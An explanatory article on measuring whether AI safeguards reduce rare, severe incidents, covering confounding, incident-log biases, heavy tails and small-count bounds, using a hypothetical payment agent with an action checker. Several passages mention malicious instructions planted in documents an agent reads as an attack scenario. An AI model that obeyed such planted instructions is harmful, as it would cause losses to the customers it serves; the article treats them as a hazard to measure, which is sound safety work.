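# Measuring whether a safeguard reduces rare, severe AI incidents

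## What does it mean for a safeguard to reduce severe incidents?

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit the harm an AI system does, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a person who must approve large payments. Developers and regulators want to know whether safeguards prevent the worst incidents, those that kill someone or ruin a business. These incidents are rare, so there is little evidence about them, and the systems and their uses keep changing as it accumulates.

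Two branches of statistics are relevant to this problem. Causal inference separates the effects of an action from what merely happens alongside it. Extreme value theory deals with events as extreme as any on record, or more so. Researchers have begun to combine the two, mostly to study weather and economics. *Causal methods for climate extremes* (Engelke, 2024) gives the example of how new flood infrastructure affects a one-in-a-hundred-year flood.

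A hypothetical company sells an AI agent that reads mail, edits files and pays invoices for small firms. Each task a customer gives the agent is one session. The company has built a checker, a second program that reads every action the agent proposes and blocks the ones that look wrong. The company wants to know how the checker affects the worst losses.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

An incident log is a record of harmful or nearly harmful events, kept by a company, a regulator or a public database. Its contents depend on how those events are defined. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The second category includes many of the events that safety engineers call near misses. From here on, "hazard" has a different meaning, taken from the statistics of extreme events: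 the outside stress on a system, such as the force of a storm or an attack, as distinct from the resulting harm.

A severe incident is one above a stated level of harm. Someone has to set that level before looking at the data, because an analyst who sets it afterwards can pick one that makes the safeguard look good. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The invented company uses a clearer threshold and calls an incident severe when a customer loses more than $100,000.

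A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure might be measured in miles driven for a robotaxi, or in sessions or hours for an agent. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six new incidents in September 2026, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how much model activity produced them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, raw counts mix at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much the systems are used, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. To separate these, they propose questions of a fixed form, which ask how many harmful events occur per period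 among some group with some opportunity for harm. For the company, the question might be how many sessions in a year end in a loss above $100,000, among those in which the agent can pay money.

The severe incident rate depends on which sessions the company includes in the denominator. Counting every session, including the many in which the agent only drafts a letter, gives a lower rate than counting only sessions with access to a bank account. Both rates are correct, but they describe different populations. For this reason, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats exposure as part of what an evaluator sets out to measure, rather than as a correction to make afterwards.

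Even a well-defined rate that falls over time is weak evidence for a safeguard, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the safeguard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and near misses and finds use rising substantially faster. In the scheme of Mengesha and colleagues, growing exposure with falling harm per unit of exposure suggests that existing safeguards are working. They may be, but the same decline would appear if the newest users handed over easier tasks.

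### With the checker and without it

A session with the checker on will end in some loss to the customer, usually zero. The same session with the checker off might end in a different loss. Statisticians call these two losses the session's potential outcomes, and the checker's effect on that session is the difference between them. Each session runs only once, so only one of its potential outcomes can be observed. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2021) call this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*. Researchers therefore compare protected sessions with other, unprotected ones. As *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains, this comparison gives the right answer if the unprotected sessions turn out the way the protected ones would have without the checker.

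Often they would not have. Suppose the company switches the checker on mainly for payroll work, where more money is at stake, and suppose the checker really does halve the severe rate everywhere:

| Kind of session | Severe rate without checker | Severe rate with checker | Sessions without | Sessions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 6 per million | 3 per million | 2 million | 8 million |
| Scheduling | 1 per million | 0.5 per million | 8 million | 2 million |

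The unprotected sessions produce 12 + 8 = 20 severe incidents and the protected ones 24 + 1 = 25. The checker halves the risk in every kind of session, yet it appears to raise the total by a quarter. This is confounding, which occurs when protected and unprotected use differ in some way besides the safeguard that also affects incidents. Comparing protected with unprotected sessions separately for payroll and for scheduling fixes the problem if the recorded differences between sessions capture everything that affects both which sessions get the checker and whether they have severe incidents. This condition is called unconfoundedness or exogeneity. Data on past sessions cannot prove that it holds, but a company can ensure that it does by assigning the checker by coin flip.

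Comparing like with like also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of use must occur both with and without the safeguard. If the company makes the checker compulsory for payroll, no unprotected payroll sessions exist, and any estimate for payroll has to rely on data from scheduling. Deuber and colleagues define overlap as requiring that the probability of treatment, given what is known about a unit, stays a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* points out that overlap is the only one of the usual assumptions that an analyst can check directly against the data. For severe incidents, the check will often show too little overlap, because a prudent company insists on the safeguard for its highest-stakes uses, and most of the severe incidents would come from those uses.

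The comparison also assumes that protecting one session doesn't affect the others. If an attacker who encounters the checker moves on to unprotected customers, the checker raises the incident rate in unprotected sessions, and the difference between the groups overstates what the company would gain by protecting everyone.

### Four different questions

"Reducing severe incidents" can mean at least four things, and a safeguard may achieve one of them while doing nothing for the others.

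1. **The severe rate.** Does the checker change how many severe incidents occur per million sessions?
2. **The severity of incidents that occur.** When something goes wrong, is the loss smaller? A cap on how much the agent can pay in an hour might leave the number of incidents alone and shrink each one.
3. **A high quantile of harm.** A quantile is the level below which a stated share of outcomes fall. Take the loss that only one session in a million exceeds. Does the checker lower it? Deuber and colleagues study this change, the quantile treatment effect, at quantiles that can lie beyond the largest value in the data.
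4. **Expected harm under an extreme hazard.** Suppose someone plants malicious instructions in thousands of the documents the agent reads. In an attack that strong, how much lower is the average loss with the checker on?

The severe rate is how often sessions exceed a loss the analyst chooses, and the high quantile is the loss that sessions exceed at a frequency the analyst chooses. Both come from the same curve, which relates each size of loss to how often sessions exceed it. The difference matters in practice when the chosen frequency is very low. If sessions exceed a loss once in a hundred million, ten million sessions will contain an average of only 0.1 losses that large, so the analyst has to extrapolate to estimate its size.

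The extreme-hazard question sorts sessions by the stress they met rather than the loss they ended in. Stress and loss don't always go together, since an agent can cause a huge loss on a quiet day by misplacing a decimal point, and a strong attack can cause no loss. A checker that catches misplaced decimal points but stalls under a flood of hostile documents would lower the rate of severe incidents in ordinary weeks but wouldn't help during an attack. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, illustrate extreme hazards with hurricanes, where wind speed, rainfall and storm surge make up the hazard, infrastructure spending is the treatment, and economic loss is the outcome. Since losses may grow without limit as storms get stronger, the paper divides the treatment effect by the rate at which harm grows with the hazard to get the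 normalized extreme treatment effect (NETE).

Now suppose the company assigns the checker by coin flip, which removes confounding, and runs ten million sessions with it and ten million without. This example ignores chance variation in the counts.

| | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 10 million |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Severe incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 100 | 50 |
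| Severe incidents per million sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Severe share of incidents | 1% | 2% |

The checker halves the rate of incidents but does not change the rate of severe ones. The loss exceeded by one session in a million is also unchanged, at about $100,000 in both columns. The table has no information about extreme hazards because the company did not record how hard anyone was attacking. The severe share of incidents has doubled, which looks like bad news about severity.

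### Why logged incidents alone mislead

A safeguard can increase the share of incidents that are severe without making any incident worse. An analyst who has only the log might see 1,000 incidents from unprotected sessions, 1% of them severe, and 500 from protected sessions, 2% of them severe. The counts would look the same if the checker had prevented 500 of the 990 ordinary incidents and left the 10 severe ones unchanged. The severe rate is the incident rate multiplied by the severe share. Here the incident rate halved and the share doubled, so the severe rate did not change.

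The error can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a different measure pauses payments halfway through, and the resulting late fees bring the total to 2,500 incidents per ten million sessions, 15 of them severe. The severe share of incidents drops from 1% to 0.6%, even though the rate of severe incidents rises by half, from 10 to 15 per ten million sessions.

Random assignment makes the sessions with and without the checker comparable, but the checker then affects which sessions enter the incident log. *Post-treatment problems* (Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre, 2025) explains why restricting a sample by something the treatment can change biases the comparison even in a randomized trial. Suppose some incidents come from the agent's own slips and others from hostile documents, and the log does not record which. If the checker is good at catching slips, a larger share of the incidents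 that get past it will come from hostile documents, and those may well do more damage. Comparing logged incidents with and without the checker then means comparing different mixes of causes, even though the sessions were comparable at the start.

The best-studied version of the problem comes from policing. Police records cover civilians whom officers stopped, and race may affect whom they stop. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, show how to correct a comparison made within such records:

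true risk ratio = naive risk ratio × bias factor

The bias factor is the ratio of treated to untreated cases in the records, divided by the same ratio among all encounters, recorded or not. For the checker, the naive ratio is 2% / 1% = 2. The log holds 500 incidents from protected sessions and 1,000 from unprotected ones, a ratio of 0.5. There are equal numbers of protected and unprotected sessions overall, a ratio of 1. The bias factor is therefore 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, and the true ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which means the checker has no effect on the rate of severe incidents. The analyst needs only the ratio of protected to unprotected sessions from outside the log, not the totals. The formula assumes that the log misses no incidents, which is seldom true of real logs.

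In New York's stop-and-frisk data, Zhao and colleagues found that the naive figure may understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence by a factor of ten or more. They also constructed cases in which race raises both the chance of a stop and the chance of force during one, but the average effect among those stopped is negative. Road safety research has the same difficulty, because researchers often have data only on drivers in severe crashes. Dufournet (2018), in *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer*, modeled such crashes mathematically and found that a factor that slows drivers down and lowers their risk of causing a severe crash can appear to raise that risk.

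A question about incidents in particular is sound if the group of sessions it covers does not depend on which sessions got the checker. Hazlett and colleagues define groups by what would happen under one stated condition. For the checker, the natural group is the sessions that would have an incident without it. We cannot identify these sessions individually, but if the checker never causes a severe incident in a session that would otherwise have had no incident, its effect on the group equals its effect on all sessions divided by the share of unprotected sessions that have an incident, which is 1 in 10,000. If the checker had cut severe incidents from ten to five per ten million sessions, dividing that reduction by 1 in 10,000 would give five fewer severe incidents per thousand sessions in the group. With the numbers in the table, the effect is zero.

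### Heavy tails, and what an average hides

So far $100,000 has marked the severe end, but losses do not stop there. How much worse they get depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a bell curve they become rare extremely fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rarer only as a power of their size, and an index written γ, the extreme value index, describes how slowly. For a large enough loss t,

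P(loss > x·t) / P(loss > t) ≈ x^(−1/γ)

A larger γ means a heavier tail. With γ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so a loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer, while with γ = 1 it is only ten times rarer. The approximation applies only to the far end of the distribution, not to everyday losses.

This matters for the checker because the rate of losses above $1 million can change even if the rate above $100,000 does not. Suppose γ is 1 without the checker and 0.5 with it, and one session in a million loses more than $100,000 either way. Losses above $1 million would then occur once in ten million sessions without the checker and once in a hundred million with it. The checker would reduce the incidents the company fears most tenfold, and the expected number of these losses in a log of ten million sessions would be 1 without the checker and 0.1 with it.

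Averages often hide which part of a distribution an intervention changed. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from economics. Subsidized job training raised trainees' earnings only in the upper half of the distribution, and minimum wage increases raised wages throughout the lower tail.

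If γ is 0.5 in both columns of the table, severe losses that follow the power law from $100,000 upward average $100,000 / (1 − γ), or $200,000. If ordinary incidents cost $1,000 on average, expected losses are $2.99 million without the checker and $2.49 million with it, or about 30 cents and 25 cents per session. The company could truthfully report that its safeguard cut average losses by a sixth, but the whole saving would come from ordinary incidents.

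Luck can also easily distort the average. One loss of $1 million on either side adds ten cents per session to that side's average, twice the checker's effect. Among twenty severe incidents, the chance of at least one loss that large is nearly one in five. The problem gets worse as the tail gets heavier. If γ is 1 or more, the power law has no finite average, so the difference between two averages is no longer a meaningful quantity to estimate.

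## What do incident logs record, and what do they leave out?

Incident logs miss many of the incidents that occur, and a safeguard can change how many. For incidents of a given severity, the expected number in a log is a product of four quantities:

logged incidents = exposure × true rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

The number of incidents that happen is the true rate multiplied by exposure. An incident reaches the log only if someone detects it, which means noticing the harm and connecting it to the AI system, and it is then reported. Mengesha and colleagues divide the path to a public database into six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If each filter let through 80% of the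 incidents that reached it, the database would hold about a quarter of all incidents.

A safeguard is supposed to lower the true rate of incidents, but a log records only the product of that rate and three other factors. How much an analyst can learn about the true rate therefore depends on the information available about the other factors, which varies a lot between logs.

### Public databases

Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. The database's definition of an incident covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it held 1,460 incidents in 2026, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that reporting was even more concentrated in May 2024,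 when four named people had reported about half of the database's incidents. They also noted that contributors get nothing for reporting. If one of those four had stopped for a year, the count would probably have dropped even if just as many incidents had occurred.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial news service into incidents, hazards in the OECD's sense, and unrelated stories. This gives it broader coverage, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

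The same search in the AI Incident Database found 12 entries, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot personas designed to promote harm. A single "incident" in these databases can be one death or a hundred thousand conversations.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar hand-curated collection. Both sources define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harms that build up over months or years. Li and colleagues excluded the OECD monitor because it is curated automatically and uses a broader definition.

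*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialized catalog that covers AI agents. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates harm that happened to a real party from harm that someone only showed to be possible, which the other databases do less consistently. Only 184 records involve harm to a real party, and most of the rest are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated.

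### Mandatory reports and company logs

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires certain manufacturers and operators to report some crashes in which a driverless system or an advanced driver-assistance system was engaged at impact or in the 30 seconds before. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car did the striking.

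These triggers are much more objective than a journalist's interest, but the reports still have gaps. Companies need not report near misses. NHTSA added the damage threshold when it revised the order, so counts from before and after the revision use different definitions, and minor crashes would appear to decline even if nothing changed on the road. NHTSA also says that companies have sometimes labeled driver-assistance systems as driverless and vice versa. Most importantly, the reports count crashes but lack the exposure data, such as miles driven, needed to calculate a rate. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a program for normalized comparisons.

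California collects the data needed to calculate a collision rate for autonomous vehicles being tested on its public roads. Every company testing them must report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties.

Companies usually know their own exposure and occasionally publish it. In October 2025, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often successive models gave desired and undesired answers in difficult conversations of this kind. No public database could produce such figures, but the company decides what to look for, how to grade it and which results to release.

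| Log | Who reports | What triggers a report | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers | A public account of harm or near harm | Unknown |
| OECD monitor | Software that sorts news | News coverage of an incident or hazard | Unknown |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers who search public disclosures | A documented agent failure or vulnerability | Unknown |
| US federal crash reports | Named manufacturers and operators | A crash that meets set criteria | Not in the reports |
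| California test-vehicle reports | Companies testing on public roads | A collision | Miles driven |
| Company logs | The company's staff and software | Whatever the company monitors | Usually known to the company |

### Legal duties to report severe incidents

Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU AI Office. Nothing obliges the authorities to combine or publish these reports.

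EU lawmakers agreed to postpone incident reporting and other duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it was still preparing its guidance on how providers of high-risk systems should report serious incidents.

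California's SB 53 sets a very high bar for the incidents that developers of the most advanced models must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists these "critical safety incidents": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model doesn't meet the theft criterion if it hasn't yet hurt anyone.

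Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals once a year. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these fields measures exposure, and the reporting thresholds are so high that the totals won't show whether a year with few incidents was due to better safety or luck.

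New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI.

### News-based counts against mandatory ones

Most AI harms have no mandatory record, so analysts must rely on counts drawn from news reports. Robotaxi collisions are a rare exception, which makes it possible to check those counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, month by month, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They describe the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74.

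The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. News takes time to appear, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the news two months behind, and it was still not statistically significant.

They then sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that the series achieve:

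κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this level of agreement is close to useless. Part of the disagreement was unavoidable because the news-based series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could never match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times.

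The series also cover different incidents. The news-based one includes some outside California, some involving Teslas under human supervision, and one in which a navigation app directed drivers toward a wildfire. The low correlation therefore doesn't measure how much journalists distort the picture of California's robotaxis, but it does show that the database could not have substituted for the California record.

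The robotaxi company Cruise shows how incident logs can mislead when used to judge an intervention. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the California record, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero because its cars were off the road. In the news-based record, incidents across the sector rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the six months after the suspension. That rise is well within chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in coverage of the suspension, which made incidents more likely to be reported.

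Abraham and colleagues also used California's mileage data to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, one at least this steep would still appear about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents.

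The data don't support so strong a reading. If the estimated decline continued for four years, it would total about 1.1 incidents per million miles, a large share of the average. But the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.019, so the data are also consistent with a substantial increase. The incidents also come from several places, while the miles come only from California, so the rate can rise when companies shift their driving to other states, even if no car becomes more dangerous.

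Incident logs record severity less well than frequency. Abraham and colleagues weighted incidents by severity using a database field that rates each incident's impact from negligible to severe. None of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents since 2014 was rated severe, although they include the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Filtering the log for severe incidents would therefore miss both crashes. The field seems to reflect national-security impact, not physical harm.

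### Did TikTok's policy reduce deepfake incidents?

Abraham and colleagues also used the database to look for the effects of policies against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). No one counts deepfake use, so they approximated exposure by the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and media attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They used a regression on these measures and time to estimate the expected number of incidents each month. Their risk signal is the logarithm of the actual number minus the logarithm of the expected number.

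For each of 22 laws, company policies and other initiatives, Abraham and colleagues compared the average signal in the three months before with the three months after. TikTok's policy update of August 2020 stood out, with the signal falling by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002 after a correction for testing many events). In the main text they conclude that early action by platforms "reduced risk significantly". In the appendix they are more careful and call the comparisons descriptive, since the policies were not assigned at random and other events may have fallen in the same months.

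The appendix is right, but it understates the case against a causal reading. There is no comparison group, such as platforms that didn't change their rules. The outcome includes deepfake incidents anywhere in the world, most of which a TikTok policy could hardly affect. The low period also began in July 2020, a month before the policy, according to the algorithm Abraham and colleagues used to find when the signal changed level. They label the first 15 months of the low period "COVID-era suppression".

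There were also very few incidents to suppress. The database recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month before July 2020 and about 0.3 a month afterward, so a three-month window averaged less than one. Because the raw count rose slightly while the signal fell, the drop must come from an increase in the number of incidents the model predicted, or from how the calculation handles months with no incidents, since zero has no logarithm. A t-test comparing three months with three others can't fix this problem, and it treats neighboring months as independent.

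The same method also gives results that are implausible as causal effects. It makes Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build better detectors, look almost exactly as harmful as TikTok's policy looks helpful, with the signal rising by 1.77 standard deviations. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have made people look harder for deepfakes ("heightened adversarial discovery"). If so, the signal responds to detection, and the TikTok result could as easily reflect less detection as less harm. The signal also rose around the time of a group of early bans near January 2020, including Facebook's own ban on deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues attribute that rise to an existing upward trend.

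A convincing study would need to count deepfakes on TikTok itself, using the same method before and after the policy, and do the same on similar platforms that had no new policy.

### Controls that work leave no record

Kumar and colleagues write that their registry's counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail or whether controls work, because the registry contains neither the number of agent runs nor comparable systems without the control. Public reports also rarely include cases where a control held. If one filter stops 99 of 100 attacks, another stops none, and someone writes up one successful attack on each, the registry will show one failure for each filter. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish what happened to the control.

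Requiring approval for an agent's consequential steps may well prevent a great deal of harm, but the registry can't show whether it does. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 8% of records about simple assistants involve realized harm, as do 8% of those about approval-gated agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But most records about assistants and approval-gated agents come from researchers who reported a vulnerability before anyone was harmed, while many of those about autonomous agents come from attacks and accidents in the field. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalog the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. They don't treat these as estimates either, since only two approval-gated records in the first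 comparison came from the field.

### When the safeguard changes what gets noticed

A company that keeps its own log and knows its exposure avoids many of these problems. But many safeguards also detect incidents, and knowing the exposure doesn't correct for that. The invented company's checker, for example, reads every action the agent proposes and leaves a record that makes losses easier to notice and trace.

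Suppose the checker halves true incidents, from 20 to 10, over equal numbers of sessions. The company notices 30% of incidents without the checker, mostly through complaints, and 90% with it. Staff log every incident they notice.

| | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of detection | 30% | 90% |
| Logged incidents | 6 | 9 |

The safeguard works very well, and the log shows 50% more incidents. With equal exposure, the general relation is

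logged ratio = true ratio × detection ratio × reporting ratio

which here gives 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5. If a safeguard triples detection, it has to prevent more than two-thirds of incidents before the log shows any improvement at all.

Bias that makes a safeguard look more effective than it is is more dangerous than the reverse, because people are less likely to question a safeguard that seems to work. Suppose a company has an employee approve each large payment its AI agent proposes, and the employee approves nearly everything. When a bad payment goes through, staff may now record it as human error. If they attribute half as many bad payments to the agent as before, logged AI incidents fall by half even though customers lose just as much money.

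Detection can't exceed 100%, which limits how far the logged ratio can be from the true one. If the company knows that it noticed 30% of incidents without the checker, and is confident that the checker doesn't make detection or reporting worse, the true ratio must lie between 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and 1.5, which could mean anything from a 55% reduction to a 50% increase. If it had noticed 90% without the checker, the same logged ratio would put the true one between 1.35 and 1.5, an increase of at least 35%.

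This is a reason for some optimism about the most severe incidents, since a death on a public road rarely goes unnoticed. But it doesn't apply to every severe harm, because an agent that leaks a client's trade secrets may do millions of dollars of damage without anyone tracing it back to the agent.

### Ways to recover the true rate

The company can randomly select sessions with and without the checker, and have reviewers examine them closely without knowing which ones used it. In each group, the share of the incidents they find that were already in the log estimates the chance that an incident gets logged. Even if reviewers miss some incidents, the comparison between groups is still valid as long as they miss the same share in both.

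If severe incidents occur once in a million sessions, an audit of 100,000 sessions will most likely find none. Auditing a larger share of the sessions where severe losses are likely helps. If 10,000 of a company's ten million sessions involve payments above $100,000, the company could audit all of those and 1% of the rest, about 110,000 sessions in total. It would then count each incident found in the 1% sample as 100. This estimate is right on average, but a single severe loss found in the 1% sample adds 100 to it.

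**Two independent sources.** Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many in a second catch carry marks. This is capture-recapture, and it can work for incidents too. If one source finds n₁ incidents, a second finds n₂, and m appear in both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

With ten times the sessions of the last example, there are 200 true incidents without the checker and 100 with it. The log records 60 of the 200 and 90 of the 100. Insurance claims, which don't depend on the checker, capture half of all incidents in each case. Without the checker, that is 100 incidents, 30 of which are also in the log. With it, that is 50 incidents, 45 of which are also in the log. Multiplying the log count by the claims count and dividing by the overlap gives estimates of 60 × 100 / 30 = 200 incidents without the checker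 and 90 × 50 / 45 = 100 with it, which correctly show that the checker halves incidents.

The formula assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an incident more or less likely to appear in the other. Large losses tend to appear in both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If 50 of the 100 claims without the checker were in the log, the formula would give only 120 incidents. Public databases are particularly poorly suited to this method. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely overlapping sources, and Kumar and colleagues point out that duplicates among their own sources can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed. This kind of calculation can't count incidents that neither source could have recorded.

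When the counts are small, the estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the log records 6 incidents, there are 10 claims, and 3 incidents appear in both, the estimated total is 20 incidents. An overlap of 2 raises the estimate to 30, and an overlap of 4 lowers it to 15.

The simplest remedy is to measure harm using records that the safeguard doesn't affect. The company could check every customer's account for reversed payments and write-offs 60 days after each session, whether or not the checker was on. Air-bag deployments and hospital visits serve a similar purpose in crash data, because they depend less on how closely a company monitors its cars. Such records can miss some harms, but if they miss the same share in both groups, the ratio of the groups' harm rates is still correct.

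The company could also run the checker in the unprotected sessions, set to log suspicious actions without blocking them. Detection would then be much more similar in the two groups. Staff would have to record blocked actions separately from losses, because otherwise a payment that the checker stopped would count against it as if the money had been lost.

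## How much can a few severe incidents, or none, show?

Even a complete log will contain few severe incidents, and small counts vary a lot by chance. In the comparison of ten million sessions with the checker and ten million without it, each group had ten severe incidents. The checker's estimated effect on the severe rate was therefore zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a 63% reduction to a 168% increase. For ordinary incidents, of which there were 500 with the checker and 1,000 without it, the same calculation gives a reduction of between about 44% and 55%.

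The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents occur independently of one another and at a constant rate per unit of exposure. If the rate is λ and the exposure is n, the expected number of incidents is μ = λn, and the probability of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

When the expected number of severe incidents is 10, the actual count falls between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time. A company's count could therefore double or halve from one year to the next with no change in safety.

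### The rule of three

With k = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−λn), the probability of a clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is very close to 3, so

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, when reading reports of operations with no complications. If the company runs ten million protected sessions without a severe incident, its upper bound is 0.3 severe incidents per million sessions. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 after one incident, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

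The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, which makes it a poor tool for comparing safeguards. Suppose one safeguard has had no severe incidents in a million sessions and another has had none in ten million. Their bounds are 3 and 0.3 per million, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the number of sessions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about such comparisons, and also about combining bounds, which makes the result even more pessimistic. If the company has seen none of five kinds of severe incident in n sessions, adding the five separate bounds gives 15/n, but the bound on the total rate is still 3/n because there were no incidents of any kind.

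### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported crashes are much more common, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than people do.

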